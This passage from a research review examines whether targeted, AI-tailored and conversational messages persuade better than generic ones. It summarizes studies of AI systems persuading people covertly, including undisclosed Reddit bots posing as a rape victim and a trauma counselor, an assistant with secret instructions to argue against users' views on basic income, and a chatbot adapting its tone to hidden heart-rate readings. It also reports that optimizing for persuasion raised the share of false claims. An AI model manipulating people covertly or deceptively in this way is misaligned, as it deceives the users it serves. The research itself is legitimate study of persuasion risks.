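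A machine-learning model used these answers to estimate which video worked best on which kind of person. More than 5,000 new participants then got one of four treatments: basic information only, a random video, the video that had done best overall, or the video the model picked for people like them. This design compares targeting with the best single ad, a comparison missing from Matz and colleagues' personality studies, which compared targeted ads with deliberately mismatched ones.

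Ads that the model targeted by one trait, such as party, were about 70% more persuasive than the best single ad. If the best single ad raised support for a policy by 2 percentage points, targeted ads would raise it by about 3.4. Targeting by more traits, up to four, was no more persuasive than targeting by one.

One trait probably did as well as several for two reasons. First, political traits overlap. Knowing that someone is conservative adds little to knowing that the person is a Republican. Second, each extra trait divides the data into smaller groups. If 900 people watch a video, a model that distinguishes three parties has about 300 viewers in each group. Adding three age bands and two genders makes 18 groups of about 50, and the estimates for each become so noisy that the model often picks the wrong video. A campaign with millions of responses could overcome this second problem, but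 the traits would still overlap.

The gain also depended on the issue. On immigration, the targeted ads were more than twice as persuasive as the best single ad, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, but on basic income there was no comparable advantage. Targeting can help only if different ads work best on different groups, as in the bookshop example. Immigration may meet this condition because the parties disagree about what is at stake, so an argument that appeals to one side may put off the other. If the same argument against basic income works best on nearly everyone, even a perfect model will pick the same ad as a simple test. This explanation fits the results, but two issues are too few to confirm it.

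In a second experiment, the researchers had the broader goal of moving people's political views to the left in general, and the model could choose which issue to raise with each person. For this goal, targeting did not improve on testing alone. Gilbert + Tobin report that targeting did slightly worse than showing everybody the best single video, though clearly better than showing untested videos.

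David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting is "clearly not mind control" and doubts that campaigns can match the results outside a survey. A campaign has to buy its training data through surveys, whereas a shop can count its sales.

*Does Microtargeting Work?*, a smaller study by the political scientist Musashi Jacobs-Harukawa, found a much larger effect. On October 28, 2020, six days before the presidential election, he showed each of 1,500 people one of five real ads against Biden, picked at random. The ads were clearly aimed at different audiences, such as gun owners, veterans and Black voters. In less than an hour, he trained a model on the responses to predict how much a person would like Biden after each ad, given nine facts such as age, income and ideology. He then showed each of the next 900 people the ad predicted to make them like Biden least.

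Targeting made no detectable difference on average across all participants and had no effect on Democrats or Republicans. Among 586 people who supported neither party and had not yet voted, it increased the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and cut the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1 points. Jacobs-Harukawa calculates that a 7.1-point drop among such voters would have reversed the result in Arizona, where 35.1% of voters were registered without a party and Biden won by 0.3 points. That drop would have lowered Biden's statewide share by about 2.5 points, so an eighth of it would have been enough to reverse the result.

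These figures are probably too high. They measure the difference between two ways of choosing an ad, yet they are about ten times as large as the average effect that Hewitt and colleagues found for seeing a presidential ad at all. With 586 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 8.7 points runs from roughly zero to 17, and the result for voting intention is not statistically significant under another standard method. The untargeted group also took the survey first, so the two groups could differ by more than chance, although Jacobs-Harukawa checked for this and found no sign of it. On the other hand, the Swayable ads were all for Democrats, and he cites other research in which messages about Biden varied much more in their effects than messages about Trump.

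The control group saw random ads, so the experiment does not show that targeting beats showing everyone the best single ad. Jacobs-Harukawa partly addresses this by calculating that 98% of the gain among unaligned voters came from better matching of ads to voters, not from showing the stronger ads more often. But this calculation only divides up the gain over random ads. To test whether showing everyone the best of the five ads would have worked equally well, he would have needed a third group that saw only that ad.

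Narrower targeting has not done better. The LSE Impact Blog (2025) reports that climate policy messages aimed at very small groups were not a uniquely powerful means of persuasion, even though different groups prefer different measures. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* compared messages customized by AI with a generic one and found no clear benefit from customization.

### From a survey to an election

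All these gains from testing and targeting come from surveys, which differ from real campaigns in ways that mostly make ads look stronger. Survey participants are more likely to pay attention to an ad. In the experiments by Coppock and colleagues, 92 to 95% of the people assigned to a campaign ad recalled seeing one, while people at home can leave the room or scroll past. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly.

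Another difference is that a survey measures an ad's effect within minutes, while the election may be months away. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) quote Kalla and Broockman's conclusion that early persuasion "has decayed" by election day and that persuasion near election day "fails reliably". If some ads' effects fade faster than others, the ad that wins in the survey may not be the one that most affects the vote. Hewitt and colleagues found little research on whether this happens.

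A survey also leaves out the other side's reply. An ad that praises a candidate's record may win the test and then fail because the opponent attacks that record the following week. The evidence is fairly reassuring, though. Coppock and colleagues repeated some of their tests at different times in the 2016 race, as rival messages came and went, and each ad worked about equally well each time. Hewitt and colleagues reanalyzed tests of policy ads that other researchers had repeated after six months, and the ads that did better in the first round tended to do better in the second.

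Field experiments may instead underestimate the effect of ads. Aggarwal and colleagues quote a pollster who compared testing a single ad to feeding someone one potato chip and checking their health. Their trial avoids this objection because 754 views is a lot of exposure. But it took place in states already full of political advertising, where even a large campaign adds little to what people see.

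Hewitt and colleagues assume that the effects of all ads shrink by the same proportion between a survey test and a real election, so an ad that is 50% better in the test is also 50% better on television. No one has tested this assumption, as they acknowledge, because doing so would take a large field experiment with many different ads. If the differences between ads shrink faster than the average effect, campaigns should spend less on testing than the amount that worked best in the simulation.

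In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Alexander Coppock says that the small effects he and his colleagues measured could still decide a close election. In the 2020 presidential tests, an ad one standard deviation above average gained 0.3 percentage points more than an average ad. If every voter in Arizona had seen the better ad instead of an average one, and a tenth of the difference had lasted until election day, it would have changed about 1,000 of the state's 3.4 million votes. Biden won Arizona by about 10,500 votes, so the better ad would not have changed the result there, but it could have in a state decided by a few hundred votes.

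Testing helps more in elections below the presidency, where voters know less about the candidates. In the 2018 tests the spread between ads was 1.5 points, five times as large, so under the same assumptions a better ad would change about 15 votes in every 10,000. That is still a small number, and in a race close enough for it to matter, bad weather or a local news story could also decide the result. Aggarwal and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the popular claim that Russian Facebook ads won Trump the 2016 election by changing who voted. They consider it implausible, since the ads cost $150,000, less than a fiftieth of Acronym's budget.

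## Whether messages tailored by AI persuade better than generic ones

In the targeting experiments with political ads, researchers picked from a handful of finished videos. A language model can instead write a new message for each recipient, using whatever the sender knows about that person. To find out whether this *tailoring* makes messages more persuasive, a researcher has to compare the tailored message with a generic one that the same model wrote from an equally good prompt.

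It is easier for a tailored message to outperform no message, or one meant for a different kind of person, than to outperform a generic one. A tailored message will usually persuade better than no message, but a generic message might have done just as well. If it outperforms a mismatched message, as in the Facebook personality ads, that may show only that bad matching makes a message less persuasive.

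### The first studies

In 2024 Matz and colleagues, who had run the Facebook personality campaigns, reported studies in which OpenAI's models wrote the messages. Most of the studies asked people to rate messages written for different personalities or moral outlooks, such as an iPhone ad for extraverts and another for introverts. Of 33 effects, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

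Only the last study included a generic ad. The researchers already knew the personalities of 297 people and had ChatGPT write each of them ads for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, fitted to the person's most pronounced trait. When only the first ad people saw for each product is counted, the tailored Rome ad scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than the generic one, and people said they would spend $117 more on the trip, though no one actually bought anything. For the sneakers, the differences were smaller and could be due to chance. The generic prompt asked only for a short ad for the trip, so some of the gain may come from giving the model something specific to write about. An ad tailored to a different personality would have tested this, but the study didn't include one.

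Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real British political ads for people high or low in openness to experience. About 800 people rated ten of ChatGPT's ads on a five-point scale. They found an ad less persuasive the further its level of openness was from their own, but only by about 0.03 points for each standard deviation of mismatch. The effect was smaller with GPT-3's ads and not quite statistically significant.

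Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter when ads reach many people, and calculate that good matching would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But the calculation counts a person as persuaded when their rating of the ad passes the midpoint of the scale, which is much less than changing their vote. The study also compared better-matched ads with worse-matched ones, not with a generic ad. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), a later study by Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, compared targeted and non-targeted political ads, with and without pop-up warnings, and found that the warnings did not remove the targeted ads' advantage.

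The largest of the early experiments measured opinions instead of ratings and compared tailored messages with strong generic ones. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), 8,587 Americans reported ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read a 200-word argument written by GPT-4 on one of four issues. The argument was either generic, tailored to between one and nine of their own traits, or tailored to traits they did not have. A control group read nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved support for its position, compared with the control group.

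| Issue | Generic | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored arguments did no better than the generic ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. The p-value for the average difference (0.226) implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3.6 to +0.8 points, so on these issues GPT-4's tailoring is unlikely to have added as much as 1 point. Each extra trait given to the model added 0.13 points, which could be chance.

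### Ratings, opinions and the choice of rival

The studies disagree partly because they compare tailored messages with different alternatives. In Hackenburg and Margetts's study, tailored arguments about NATO were nearly six times as persuasive as mismatched ones but a third less persuasive than the generic argument. Simchon and colleagues, and Matz and colleagues in most of their studies, compared tailored messages only with mismatched ones.

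Whether tailoring appears to work also depends on the outcome measured, because people can recognize that a message suits them without being moved by it. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, readers of tailored arguments were 4.3 points more likely than readers of generic ones to say that the message would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves, but their opinions did not change more. Simchon and colleagues defend the use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which rated persuasiveness had a correlation of 0.41 with measures of attitudes or intentions, which accounts for only about a sixth of the variation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats rated persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes, citing experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change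 their donations.

Tailored replies to abusive comments have done better than generic ones in some tests and worse in others. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, built 36 versions of a system that answers toxic comments on Reddit. Some versions used the preceding messages in the thread, the user's last ten posts or a summary of the user's interests and style. Recruited readers, who had not written the abuse themselves, found replies from a few of the simpler combinations more persuasive than generic replies, but several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse. Cima and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues that measured what the abusive users did next. It found that replies tailored to the hateful post could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

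Neither point fully settles the matter, because the studies also differed in subject and in the traits they used. Personality may help more in selling a weekend in Rome than age and party do in arguing about sanctions. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that the null result did not show that AI tailoring fails. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed. They had described their result as a lower bound because stronger models might tailor better. But stronger models also write better generic messages, so the gap between tailored and generic messages may not grow.

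### Newer experiments

The fairest test so far of tailored against generic text found no clear difference. For *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on political topics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's stated view in one of four ways:

- a generic written message
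- a written message tailored to facts such as age, religion, income, occupation and party
- a six-turn conversation in which the model presented arguments
- a six-turn *motivational interview*, in which the model asked questions meant to help people find their own reasons to change

Control groups read about board games or chatted about them. For both written messages, the prompt told GPT-4 to act as an expert in persuasion and follow a series of steps, so the generic message was a strong baseline.

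The two written messages and the direct conversation moved attitudes by similar amounts, generally 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The motivational interview was often the weakest method, and on immigration it had no detectable effect. The researchers had expected persuasiveness to rise from the first method to the last.

Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could have detected differences between methods of more than about 1.5 points. The 70% advantage that Tappin and colleagues found for targeted videos would have been about 2 points here, so the experiments could have detected it. They could easily have missed a smaller but still useful advantage. If a generic message moves people by 3 points, an undetected gain of 1 point would make the tailored message a third more persuasive.

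When GPT-4 tailored the messages, it changed the presentation but mostly kept the argument, which may help explain the result. The researchers had another model summarize the core argument of every message, and the summaries for generic and tailored messages overlapped strongly. The researchers wanted the arguments to stay similar so they could study customization separately from the quality of the arguments. But a campaign would want tailoring to find different arguments for different people, and these experiments tested little of that.

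Donations are a stricter test of persuasion than opinions because they cost participants money. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave people a ten-cent bonus and showed them six short posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to someone quite different.

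In the first experiment, with 658 participants, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, tailored posts raised 13.7% of the bonus and generic posts 11.1%, a statistically significant difference worth about a quarter of a cent. These figures combine human and AI posts. The AI posts were the same in both experiments, so better AI writing cannot explain why a significant gain appeared only in the second. The second experiment used new human posts, written by people for readers like themselves. Its readers rated the generic and tailored AI posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7.

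The six posts competed for the same ten cents, so Caffier and colleagues measured how people divided their gifts. Their design could not show whether tailored appeals make people more generous or only take money from other charities. The study is still the best evidence here that tailoring can affect what people do, though the sum was tiny and the first experiment did not find the same gain.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), by Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, often comes up in this debate, but it tests whether AI writes as persuasively as people do. The first study used ads tailored to people high in openness or neuroticism. Participants chose the AI ad over the human one 51.1% of the time, which is a tie. The second study used untargeted ads built on general principles such as authority and scarcity, and participants chose the AI ad 59.1% of the time. Neither study compared a tailored ad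 with a generic one, and the second used new ads with images as well as text, so the difference between the results doesn't show that AI is better at generic persuasion than at tailoring.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (0.02 standard deviations, which could be chance). Results varied a lot between studies. Only one of the 12 estimates involved personalization, so the meta-analysis cannot show whether tailoring works. It does suggest that a generic message from a language model is, on average, about as persuasive as one from a person, which makes it a demanding standard for a tailored message to beat.

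### The covert experiment on Reddit

All these participants knew they were in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView to see how AI persuades people who don't know they are being studied. People on the forum state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply convinces them to reconsider, they award its writer a *delta*.

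The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, assigned to posts at random. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalized replies, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Community-aligned replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas. In every case the software wrote 16 candidate replies, an AI judge picked one by knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted it after a delay of about 15 minutes.

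| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers had not asked users or moderators for consent, and had broken the forum's rule against AI comments. Their accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had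 checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

Critics also said the experiment had damaged the forum, whose members argue in good faith because they believe they are talking to people. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked first, and that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on anyone. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication because it considered the risks minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit was considering legal action and that the university then said the results would not be published.

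The draft is therefore unlikely ever to undergo peer review, and its numbers have other weaknesses. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because they dropped every post that its author later deleted. If the replies influenced who deleted their posts, the sample is misleading. Some of the deltas may be due to the accounts' invented life stories. A delta is also a public gesture on a forum built around awarding them, and the researchers did not check whether anyone still held the new opinion a week later. The success rate also depends on what one counts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%.

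The comparison with human users, which made the headlines, is the weakest part of the study. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to people and AI, and each AI reply was the best of 16 candidates, whereas ordinary users do not write 16 replies and choose one.

The results also don't show that personalization helped. The Decoder describes personalized AI as the most persuasive, but its lead over generic AI was 1.2 percentage points. If the three groups were similar in size, each had about 160 posts, and chance could produce a gap of 8 points in either direction. Taken at face value, the draft's results match the survey experiments' finding that a good generic argument accounts for nearly all of the persuasive effect.

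### Why tailoring adds so little

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest one explanation, which is that the same argument is often the best for nearly everyone. This fits Das and colleagues' test of COVID appeals, in which supporters and opponents of health rules preferred much the same messages. A model that tailors its text may also have to leave out a stronger argument. In a 200-word text on sanctions against China, for example, a paragraph chosen for a retired churchgoer replaces one that would have worked on most people.

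Another explanation is that the sender's data are too crude. Suppose a town wants support for a new bus line and can argue either that fares will be cheap or that the air will be cleaner. For 60% of residents, the fares argument raises support by 6 points and the air argument by 2. For the other 40%, the effects are reversed.

| Strategy | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| Fares argument to everyone | 4.4 points |
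| Model picks the better argument for 55% of residents | 4.2 points |
| Model picks the better argument for 65% of residents | 4.6 points |
| Each resident gets the better argument | 6.0 points |

Matching everyone to the right message would add 1.6 points, but a model that predicts the match from age and party, and is right 65% of the time, would add only 0.2. If the model were right less than 60% of the time, tailored messages would persuade less than a generic one. A gain of 0.2 points is also nearly impossible to detect. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need about 245,000 people per strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

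Language models have particular trouble with such guesses. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research in which models misjudged the opinions of specific demographic groups, and training on human approval pushed them towards a group's most common view. A model told that a reader is a Democrat may then write for a stereotypical Democrat. The live Facebook ad that greeted older hikers by their age relied on a similar stereotype. A sender who infers traits from someone's posts will also sometimes get them wrong, and in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, arguments tailored to the wrong traits were only half as persuasive as generic ones.

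### What a single message cannot show

In most of these experiments, the model wrote once, the researchers measured the result once, and the model received no feedback on the reader's reaction. The experiments therefore test how well a model can predict from a short profile what will persuade a person, rather than *adaptive selection*, in which a sender records the response to each message and uses it to choose the next.

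Tappin and colleagues' work suggests that people's actual responses to messages may be a better basis for matching than their traits alone. Their targeting relied on thousands of people's reactions to particular videos instead of a model's assumptions about Republicans or women, and it beat the best single video mainly on one of two issues. In the bus example, responses from a few thousand residents could show which kinds of people prefer which argument, and a resident's own answer to the first leaflet could improve the choice of the second.

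However, learning from past responses does not guarantee a better message. The Zurich team's community-aligned replies, written by a model trained on arguments that had won deltas, did about half as well as the generic ones. The model learned one style from everyone's past awards and received no feedback on its own replies.

A proper test would run for several rounds and randomly assign people to at least four groups. The first would get the best generic message each round, and the second would get messages tailored to a fixed profile. For the third, software would choose messages based on how similar people responded, and for the fourth, it would also use each person's own earlier responses. The difference between the last two groups would show how much the sender gains by learning about each person. The exercise study by Hofer and colleagues came closest to this design, but it had 54 people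 and used ratings of helpfulness as its outcome.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views on basic income for eight weeks shifted those views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. However, basic income came up in an average of only two or three conversations per user, and never came up with 40% of users. The experiment also did not use people's reactions to select the arguments that worked on them, so it did not test adaptive selection.

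## AI conversations that adapt to one person

A chatbot can ask a person what they object to, while the writer of a leaflet has to guess. In an example from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower, in-state fees at public colleges. The participant objected that the money should go to residents who had contributed to the community. The chatbot answered that many undocumented students grew up in the state and that their families often pay local taxes. The participant then objected that the students had not followed the legal process. The chatbot replied that many have no legal process to follow and offered to explain why, and the participant agreed to hear more.

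A conversation like this is a small-scale form of personalized testing. Each argument is a variant, and the model uses the person's reply as feedback to write the next one. It is a poor experiment because nobody can see how the same person would have reacted to a different argument, and a polite reply can look like agreement. But it eases the shortage of data that makes it hard to learn about one person by email. A shop that emails Maria every week learns only whether she opened the message, while a conversation with a chatbot can reveal within a minute which argument she rejects and why.

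### How much a conversation adds

The largest study of such conversations is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after talking to an AI model. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, and told each model which side to argue. Participants had to stay for at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. They averaged seven turns, or about nine minutes, although they would have been paid the same if they had left earlier.

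Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by the same model. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for its messages, a difference of 2.9 points, or 41%. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Earlier, smaller experiments by Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage.

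Answering people's objections may account for only part of the gain, because nine minutes of conversation also contain far more argument than 200 words. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing some people a transcript of somebody else's conversation, which would contain the same amount of argument without being tailored to them.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether personal data made the chatbots more persuasive. They put participants' initial opinions and reasons in the prompt, trained models on conversations labelled with such data and nine further facts, or used the data to select replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the 9.4-point average effect of a conversation. No method added more than 1 point. The chatbots without the data also read what participants wrote and responded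 to it, so the 0.43 points measure only the effect of adding personal data to a conversation that already adapts to the person.

The choice of strategy made more difference. The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts. The best one, with instructions to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that said only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies more tailored to the listener did worse than the basic prompt: *moral reframing*, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and *deep canvassing*, which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences. Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

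### Picking the best of twelve replies

In most of these conversations, the model did not use anything it had learned from earlier people. To change that, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations with GPT-4o. The reward model predicted, from the conversation so far, how far the person's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot generated 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the third experiment, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

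| Models | Gain from the reward model |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, small and large versions | 2.3 points |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 (second experiment) | −0.1 points, which could be chance |
| Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 (third experiment) | 0.8 points |

The commercial models may have gained less because their developers had already trained them to answer consistently. If the 12 candidates are nearly the same, picking the best one achieves little, just as it would with 12 similar emails. The software also chose only among replies from a single prompt, so a sender whose candidates used different strategies could probably gain more.

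The small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A sender therefore needs the data but not the best model. Collecting 56,283 conversations would cost about $135,000 if each cost about $2.40, as paid conversations with opinion questions did in Chen and colleagues' work. Training Llama to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations needs less data, but it added only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

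With the reward model, the share of Llama's claims that fact-checking software rated as accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. Other ways of raising persuasiveness reduced accuracy more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Asking the newer version for facts and evidence reduced that share from 78% to 62%. The software rated 81% of all 466,769 claims as accurate.

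Earlier experiments with simulated audiences did not establish whether false claims are more persuasive to real people. In these conversations, they apparently were not. When the researchers told the large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more claims changed people's opinions more, but for a given number of claims, more false ones did not help. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of producing many facts quickly. If so, a sender could check claims before sending them and lose little persuasive power, but a sender who measures only opinions will not notice the false claims.

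Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the best model, prompt, training and personal data would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

### Debates, elections and campaign ads

Personal data seemed to help much more in an earlier, smaller study. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Each side made an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In some debates, GPT-4 or one of the human debaters received the opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics.

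People who debated GPT-4 when it had this information had 81.7% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated a human (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). If 30% of those who debated a human ended up closer to their opponent's view, about 44% of those who debated GPT-4 would. When GPT-4 didn't have the information, the odds were 21% higher than with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. Human debaters did not benefit from having the information.

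The 81.7% combines the effect of having an AI opponent with the effect of the data, though it is often quoted as the effect of personalization. The odds for GPT-4 were about 50% higher with the data than without it (1.817 divided by 1.213). With 150 debates in each of these groups, that difference is close to what chance could produce. The format may also have made personal data more useful, because a debater with three turns has few chances to learn about an opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate comes from far more people and is much more precise, so it is the better guide to ordinary conversations.

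Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues studied candidate choice instead of opinions on policies. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they randomly matched 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. Each chatbot slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported its candidate and had a larger effect on those who opposed that candidate. Joe Wilkins of Futurism reports that the Harris chatbot changed the choice of about one participant in 21, and the Trump chatbot about one in 35. These figures reflect stated intentions, since nobody could observe the votes.

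Experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland had similar results. In all three countries, facts about policy were more persuasive than talk about personality, and chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

Those effects are hard to compare with the 0.8 points for an average presidential ad in 2020, which is much smaller but comes from different people and different elections. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. In two surveys with 19,145 people, seven models from 2025 argued about immigrants' college fees and the minimum wage. On fees, the first four models raised the share of people who took their side by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign video of 30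 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the figures were about 14 and 6 points. This comparison is weaker because the video failed to load, so the researchers had to adjust a result from their earlier study.

In the second survey, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 18.7 points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. Asking the model to use facts and evidence, the prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, did not help in general. It raised Claude's effect from 17 to 20 points but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. A sender who reuses a prompt that worked on another model may lose nearly half the effect, and has to test again with each new model.

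The conversations were also rather one-sided. In the second survey, the typical participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot 757. A few sentences can reveal an objection but little else about a person, and most of what the chatbot writes may be much the same for everyone with a similar view.

### Changing a mind and getting a signature

A campaign usually wants people to do something, such as vote, sign a petition or donate. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the methods that change opinions also change actions. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to a chatbot about either a neutral subject or one of eight real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address,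 and agreed to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They had smaller effects on money. In the first experiment, participants gave the organization an extra 8 pence from a bonus payment. In the second, the share who chose the organization over another charity rose by 6.1 points.

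The researchers then compared versions of the chatbot and found that those that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither differs clearly from zero, but with so few points the true correlations could be quite large. The 95% confidence interval for the first, by the standard formula, runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. Random error in the measured effects also pulls such correlations towards zero.

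The results for particular strategies are stronger evidence. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act added 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies added 23.7. People who said they had learned more were no more likely to sign. Opinions also changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mostly from those who did.

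This makes it risky to optimize one outcome as a stand-in for another. Suppose a charity tests the eight strategies by surveying opinions, then uses the one that supplies facts to collect signatures. At these rates, it would get about 7 or 8 fewer signatures per 100 conversations than with the combined strategy. Conversely, a party that trains its chatbot on sign-ups may make it very good at mobilizing supporters but no better at winning over opponents. The reward model described above was trained on changes in opinion, so it may not increase votes or donations.

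### Adapting to a heartbeat

A chatbot can also respond to signals that people do not know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. The headsets measured heart rate and pupil size throughout. In two of the conversations, the software passed these measurements to the model with instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. Participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

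Participants rated the chatbot with access to their measurements 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale, before they knew about this access. Across all four conversations, they shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had access. They moved towards that position in 53% of conversations with access and 26% of those without.

The experiment does not show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. Only the version with access to the measurements was told to adapt its tone, and it also asked fewer questions. That more assertive style might have worked equally well without any measurements. A better test would give both versions the same instruction, but give one the participant's own heart rate and the other someone else's. Until someone runs that test with more than 24 people, the study is better evidence that hidden adaptation is technically easy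 than that it persuades people.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these experiments paid people to have a conversation on a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's field experiment, mentioned in the previous section, examined what happens when users choose what to talk about. The researchers built an assistant much like ChatGPT, with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks, from August to September 2026:

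- 1,422 people had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income.
- 1,106 people had the normal assistant.
- 632 people had the normal assistant, followed by one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The assistant had secret instructions to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. Velez and colleagues chose the subject because few people hold firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money.

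| | Covert, eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
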